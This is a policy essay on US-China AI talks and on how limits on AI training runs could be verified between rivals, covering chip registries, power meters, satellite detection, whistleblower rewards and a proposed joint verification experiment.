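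The climate talks are the most worrying case for supporters of AI cooperation. China suspended them over Taiwan, even though both countries gain from limiting climate change and neither loses much by discussing it. In Shenzhen, Xi again warned that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

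### Can the two governments keep safety separate from rivalry?

After Shenzhen, Bessent said that keeping humans involved in military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he insisted that the United States must stay ahead in AI. His reasoning works for some risks, such as a Chinese AI system starting a war by mistake, which the United States would want to prevent even while competing with China. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tension is high.

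But Bessent has also made the opposite case. In May he doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were leading. Chan similarly told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks, though Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely. If they are right, Chinese models catching up might make Washington less willing to talk, just when a misunderstanding could be most dangerous.

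Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the competition limits what the two governments can achieve. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He still considers dialogue useful for understanding risks and building confidence.

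The calm in Shenzhen is hard to interpret because the chip dispute may have encouraged it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that China needs to stop the spiral of new export controls. On this view, Xi was friendly because he wanted to discourage further restrictions. That would still be linkage, since the chip dispute would have affected the meeting by making it warmer.

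Washington may have adjusted its timing as well. HeadTopics cites US media reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. On the day the new rule came out, he told reporters he didn't think it wise to insult China just before arriving. He accepted one rule before the summit, but nobody can know which others he would have approved if no summit had been planned.

These cases are evidence that chip controls do not automatically end safety talks, but there are too few of them to show that the two issues are independent. Leaders had planned most of the meetings before the new controls appeared. A dispute can also reduce what a meeting covers without cancelling it. For example, officials angry about chips might keep meeting on schedule but avoid exchanging test methods.

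The AI safety talks also depend on trade relations more than they need to, because Bessent and He Lifeng lead both sets of talks. A breakdown in the trade talks could therefore interrupt the AI dialogue even if nobody intended it to. Technical staff with their own instructions could keep an incident channel running through a tariff dispute.

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So far, the AI dialogue has existed only while the truce has been in force.

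## How limits on AI could be verified between rivals

So far, the AI dialogue has covered warnings and testing methods. A limit on AI development, such as a cap on the size of training runs, would require more of both governments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a country that holds back alone could put itself at a strategic disadvantage. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept a cap unless it can tell whether the other is cheating.

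The prisoner's dilemma over untested models gives a rough idea of how much checking would be enough. A government that keeps its promise loses 1 in every round. A cheater loses nothing until its rival finds out, and 5 in every round after that. Let q be the chance that the rival finds out in any given round, and let d again be the weight a government gives the next round. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

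d ≥ 1 / (1 + 4q)

If the rival always finds out, d has to be at least 0.2, as before. If q is 0.1, d has to be at least 0.71, and if q is zero, no government that discounts the future at all will comply. Checking can therefore work even when it is far from perfect. A government with a d of 0.8 would keep its promise if its rival had just a 6.25% chance per round of noticing a violation.

The formula fails if one secret training run could decide the contest, because the winner would have no later punishment to fear. A government that expects AI to speed up AI research would therefore want much more certainty than one that expects steady progress.

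### Which promises need checking

A shared test procedure or reporting format needs very little verification, because neither side gains by abandoning it. A cap on training runs needs more, because a country that exceeds it gets a better model, and the violation happens inside a building that outsiders can't enter.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated several kinds of agreement on how well governments could verify them.

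| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last row shows why the promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in major military action, would be hard to verify. An inspector could examine a drone without learning whether a person or software had chosen its targets, and no army wants to show a rival its targeting software.

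The rating for data centres is more encouraging than it looks, because Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed, for example, that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. But the rating is a forecast about tools that engineers have yet to build, and it depends on governments paying for them.

### The proposed methods

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks for inspectors: checking that declared chips follow the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding any chips that a government has hidden.

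| Method | What it can detect | What the rival learns | How a cheater could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared sites | Missing or extra chips | The site's hardware and security | Leave a site off the list | Usable now, with access |
| Counting chips from the factory | New chips that never reach a declared site | Who has how many chips | Smuggle chips or use old stock | Feasible, but not yet a complete system |
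| Location checks in chips | Chips that have moved | Roughly where each chip is | Steal a chip's secret key | Needs new or modified hardware |
| Records of computation | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Possibly code, data and models | Falsify records or use unexplained time | Needs years of research |
| Power meters at declared sites | The rhythm of training | How hard the site is working, and when | Disrupt the rhythm | Simulations so far |
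| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Sites and their power use | Use small or disguised sites | Satellites are in use; electricity records need local cooperation |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Possibly unrelated secrets | Employ a few loyal people | Usable now |

Inspections are the simplest of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections reveal less. Governments may hesitate to use inspections even after agreeing to them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the inspected country cannot refuse,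 but no member has yet done so (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of its tools. Chips pose an extra problem because they can switch from permitted to prohibited work without leaving the building, so an inspector who counts them still doesn't know what they have computed.

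One way to verify limits is to make the operator keep records it can't rewrite later. During training, the operator regularly computes a short code from the model's parameters and gives it to the inspectors. The code doesn't reveal the parameters, but any change to them would produce a different code. The inspectors later pick a stretch of the run at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats it. If the repeat produces the same code, the chips probably did what the operator declared during that stretch. Harack and colleagues suggest doing the sensitive checks in a data centre that both governments build and guard, so that neither sees the other's data.

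The inspectors also have to check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If its records account for 95% of those, the other 5% is about 5 × 10²³ operations. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. The unexplained 5% would be enough for five training runs of that size each month.

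Cloud companies already keep billing and basic technical data that can probably show whether a customer is training a model and how much computing power it has used, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Finding out finer details, such as which safety tests a developer ran, requires access to the developer's code and data. But a rival government would have to trust the cloud company's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world, which doesn't require both sides to trust the chips inside.

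Power meters avoid that problem too. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then use less power while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that checks a whole site's electricity supply for this cycle. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would be too high for continuous use, because with 288 five-minute periods in a day, an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily.

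They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was greatly varying how much work the chips did in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, this method required 93% to 267% more computing power to get equally good results. A thousand honest sites would produce about one false alarm a day, so inspectors would need a second method to follow up. The results come from simulated data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger the meter.

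Inspectors can start looking for undeclared chips at the factory. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, memory and packaging, so each new chip could be recorded and tracked to a declared site. Old chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

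Inspectors could use a location check to learn whether a chip has moved since they counted it. The chip answers messages from several servers, and the delay in each reply limits how far it can be from that server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is no more than 400 km away and can't be in Shanghai. The operator can make a chip seem farther away by adding a delay, but can't make it seem closer. But a cheater could extract the secret key with which the chip signs its replies and put it in another machine in Singapore.

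Verification through whistleblowers requires no new technology. Scher suggests rewards like those from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which might matter most to a Chinese engineer who has no safe way to report a state project at home.

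No single method can detect every kind of cheating. Baker and colleagues expect governments to combine chip features, network taps and sensors with whistleblowers, interviews and spying, so that a cheater who evades one method may be caught by another. They also think cheaters could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them. Until then, governments would rely mostly on people who can inspect a site or report what they know.

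### Who would notice 29,000 chips?

Suppose the two countries ban training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and one of them secretly attempts a run of that size. The run would need about 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 40 megawatts.

Satellites would probably find a large data centre if its builders made no effort to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of the cooling equipment. A site of that size can fit on 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.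 That is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A rival would also have to tell an undeclared site apart from lawful ones. There were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, according to an earlier estimate, and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of electricity around the clock. A government that suspected an undeclared site would still have to send inspectors or find an informant.

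The other methods would have mixed success. A complete chip registry would reveal that 29,000 new chips were missing, but the cheater could instead use 3% of a million unaccounted-for old chips. On-site meters and records would detect nothing at a secret site, because they would not be in place there. If the cheater instead used a declared site and disguised the rhythm of its training, it would need between 56,000 and 107,000 chips rather than 29,000, based on the extra computing power required in the simulation study.

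A patient cheater, or one that waited for better algorithms, could also make the site smaller or divide it. The table uses the fivefold yearly gain in efficiency from the chapter on China's response.

| How the cheater trains the model | H100s per site | Power per site | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 41 MW | Probably, unless disguised |
| One site, 400 days | 7,300 | 10 MW | Borderline |
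| Six sites, 100 days | 4,900 | 7 MW | Not reliably |
| Thirty sites, 100 days | 980 | 1.4 MW | Unlikely |
| One site, 100 days, after one year of progress | 5,900 | 8 MW | Not reliably |
| One site, 100 days, after two years | 1,200 | 1.6 MW | Unlikely |
| One site, 100 days, after three years | 230 | 0.3 MW | Almost certainly not |

The cooling equipment of a data centre with around 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or hospital. About 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

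Splitting a secret project across more sites can make it easier to discover, because every site needs staff, chips and power. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of discovering each site, independently of the others. Its chance of discovering at least one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, with six sites and 96% with thirty. Thirty sites are less risky than six only if the chance of discovering each one falls below about 2%. Satellites might easily miss small sites, but an informant who knew about the whole project could reveal them all.

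Better algorithms help the cheater more, because they reduce the number of chips and people it needs. They also make a fixed cap less useful. If 10²⁶ operations produce a dangerous model today, 2 × 10²⁵ would be enough a year later at the same rate of progress, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set strict caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. On the assumptions used here, a run at the lower cap needs about 290 H100s, which could fit in a few containers. A run at the higher cap needs 290,000, which would be very hard to hide.

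Governments could try to restrict research into better algorithms, but that would be even harder to verify. Scher cites a study of two well-known models, which found that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind them with fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But he notes that researchers have to test many ideas at a larger scale to learn whether the ideas work, which makes at least some of the research easier to detect.

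A cap would therefore be easiest to verify soon after governments agreed on it. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a well-disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A government that wants to slow its rival down may accept that risk, but one that thinks a single secret training run could be decisive would not.

### Calls to pace AI development

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies asked Washington to help develop such tools. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories when it came out, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, but didn't call for an immediate one. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to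 unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

OpenAI endorsed an open letter from frontier lab employees and said the world might one day need to pace AI progress, according to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American companies and policymakers feared losing the lead to China if they slowed down alone. Some experts told Fortune (2026) that the answer was a deal like those on nuclear arms, with verifiable limits on both sides.

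Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Independent evaluators would first work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

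The embedded evaluators would be a form of verification, since a company could slow down with more confidence if outsiders confirmed that its competitors had done the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the proposal and promised to admit evaluators too. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Washington would still not know what Chinese companies were doing, and Beijing would be reassured about American companies only if it trusted the evaluators.

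The responses from the two countries were discouraging. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The editorial wasn't an official reply, and Xi has since called for AI to remain under human control, but neither government has publicly offered to limit the size of its training runs.

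Amodei had given China a reason to be suspicious. He wanted its cooperation but also supported restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and he said a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci conceded that the arguments for export controls might be sound, but thought that putting them first left less room for negotiation. He suggested starting with what both sides stood to lose.

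### The trouble with tracking chips

Export officials and treaty inspectors would want much of the same information about chips, including who bought them, where they are and how they are used. A registry that exposed a secret training run could also expose smuggling. Koopmanschap and Barten list both export controls and chip registries as ways to keep new chips under monitoring. Their plan would apply a presumption of denial to any transfer outside the monitored group, as BIS already does for most sales of advanced chips to China.

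China would therefore care a lot about whether it was inside that group. A full member would help decide who else could have chips, while an outsider would face the present controls with better enforcement. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier because they leave fewer countries with large numbers of chips. They also write that cooperation might not be necessary if strong controls and security preserved the American lead. A Chinese official reading this could reasonably conclude that the United States might use a tracking system to preserve its lead and then abandon the agreement.

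Smuggled chips are a more immediate difficulty, because an honest Chinese declaration would have to include them, and American investigators could use their serial numbers to find the suppliers. If China left them out, its first declaration under the agreement would be false. The United States could promise not to prosecute anyone over chips that China declared by a certain date, but that would mean giving up evidence and pardoning past smuggling.

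Nvidia would design any checks built into its chips under American law, and Beijing would have to believe that a location check wasn't also a way to spy on the chip or switch it off. Washington would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They consider devices separate from the chips more promising, because the two countries could jointly make them with older, simpler technology and perhaps have them ready within months.

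Jointly built devices would reduce suspicion about hidden functions, but not the worry about how Washington would use the data. The two governments could limit what inspectors pass on, for example to whether a site had broken the cap. China would still have to trust American inspectors not to tell BIS what they had seen.

Verification could also give China access to better chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers used exported chips, it might replace some broad bans with narrower rules. China would accept monitoring in return, and Nvidia would regain some sales. Like any monitoring of chip sales, this would satisfy Washington only if its main worry was military use.

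### Measuring before agreeing

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but they didn't ratify it for 16 years, partly because Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately. Scientists could estimate an explosion's size from the shaking of the ground, but the shaking also depended on the local rock.

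In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Scientists could compare this direct measurement with estimates from distant seismic stations. The two governments agreed on new verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Bucknall and colleagues, who rank verification research among the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on, credit the experiment with helping arms control progress.

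The two governments had agreed on the limit before the experiment, and relations between them were improving quickly. The United States and China have not agreed on a limit for AI. Even so, the scientists did their work before the treaty bound either country, and their work gave both governments evidence about whether they could enforce it.

An AI version could be fairly small. Each government would choose an ordinary commercial data centre and let the other attach a power meter to its supply cable. The operators would train an open-weight model on some days and serve users on others, in an order unknown to the visitors, and would sometimes try to disguise the training. The visitors would then try to identify the training days from the meter readings. The experiment would provide the real measurements that the simulation study lacked, without revealing a secret model or the location of every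 chip in the country.

The Institute for Progress has recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two governments could use the dialogue to arrange an experiment like this without first settling their dispute over chips. If the visitors guessed badly, both governments would learn that they needed better meters before relying on them to enforce a cap.
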